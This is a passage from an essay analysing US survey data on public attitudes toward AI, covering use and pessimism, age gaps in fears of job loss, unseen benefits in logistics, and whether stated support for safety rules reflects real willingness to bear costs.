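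Use and pessimism have also grown together. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Gallup found that 70 percent now consider themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024, while opinions of it worsened. Use could still have a calming effect. Even if every new user had become as relaxed as today's heavy users, a 12-point difference across 13 percent of the population would have lowered national pessimism by less than 2 points, a change that almost any bad news could hide.

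The idea that familiarity with AI reassures people is hardest to support among the young. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes Quinnipiac's March poll, in which the youngest adults were the most familiar with AI and 81 percent of them expected it to reduce jobs, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers. But in May, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity might be why. Since the two polls found opposite age patterns, familiarity doesn't explain much about who expects job losses.

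Using AI may not teach people much about it. Katherine Ognyanova, who worked on the survey of 5,154 adults described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), said that use appears to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. What people do learn is also limited to the tools they use. Someone who finds that a chatbot writes good letters has a reason to worry less that the technology is useless, and perhaps more about their job, but has learned little about whether a far stronger system would stay under control.

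### Benefits that people don't see

Much of AI's most dependable work is in delivery routing, warehouse scheduling and software, where customers never see it. A customer whose parcel arrives on time is unlikely to think of the route planner. Brauner and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which only a fraction of Americans could correctly identify AI in everyday situations, and a British survey in which a quarter of people associated AI mainly with robots. Methods like A* are also no longer called AI, so people weighing AI count its new failures but not the successes of these older methods.

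Researchers may add to the problem, since none of the 71 German statements concerned logistics or programming. The closest one, about AI helping with one's own tasks, got one of the highest ratings for value. We therefore don't know what the public would think of AI's industrial uses if someone described them. Researchers could easily find out by telling a random half of a sample what AI does in a delivery network and then asking everyone the same questions.

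Knowing more about AI might not make people more grateful for it, though. Hidden AI systems also screen job applicants and set insurance prices, so people overlook some of AI's harms as well as its benefits. AI that helps a company can also hurt its staff. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders about imagining "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. Theusch's worry comes from understanding that AI could be useful in logistics.

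### What people would give up

Quinnipiac's respondents backed safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question didn't specify how long the delay would be or who would be worse off because of it. Support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned a two-year delay to a cancer drug, or higher prices. Economists usually find that people say they would pay more for something than they actually do. Similarly, polls have found that most Americans support taxing carbon emissions, but voters in Washington State rejected a charge on them in 2016 and again in 2018.

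People's use of AI is weak evidence that they don't mean what they tell pollsters. A person who gives up a chatbot loses its help without noticeably slowing the industry. People can consistently want a rule for everyone and use the product in the meantime, just as an executive can consistently ask for regulation while racing to build AI.

The local votes on data centres in November are better evidence, because they had consequences. But many voters were worried mainly about electricity bills and stood to save money from a restriction, so their votes don't show whether they would pay for safety.

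Survey answers that commit people to nothing can also understate what they would accept. In 2019, hardly anyone would have told a pollster that they would put up with closed schools and offices for months, yet most people did the following spring, once they could see the danger. A serious AI accident could change what people are willing to give up just as quickly.
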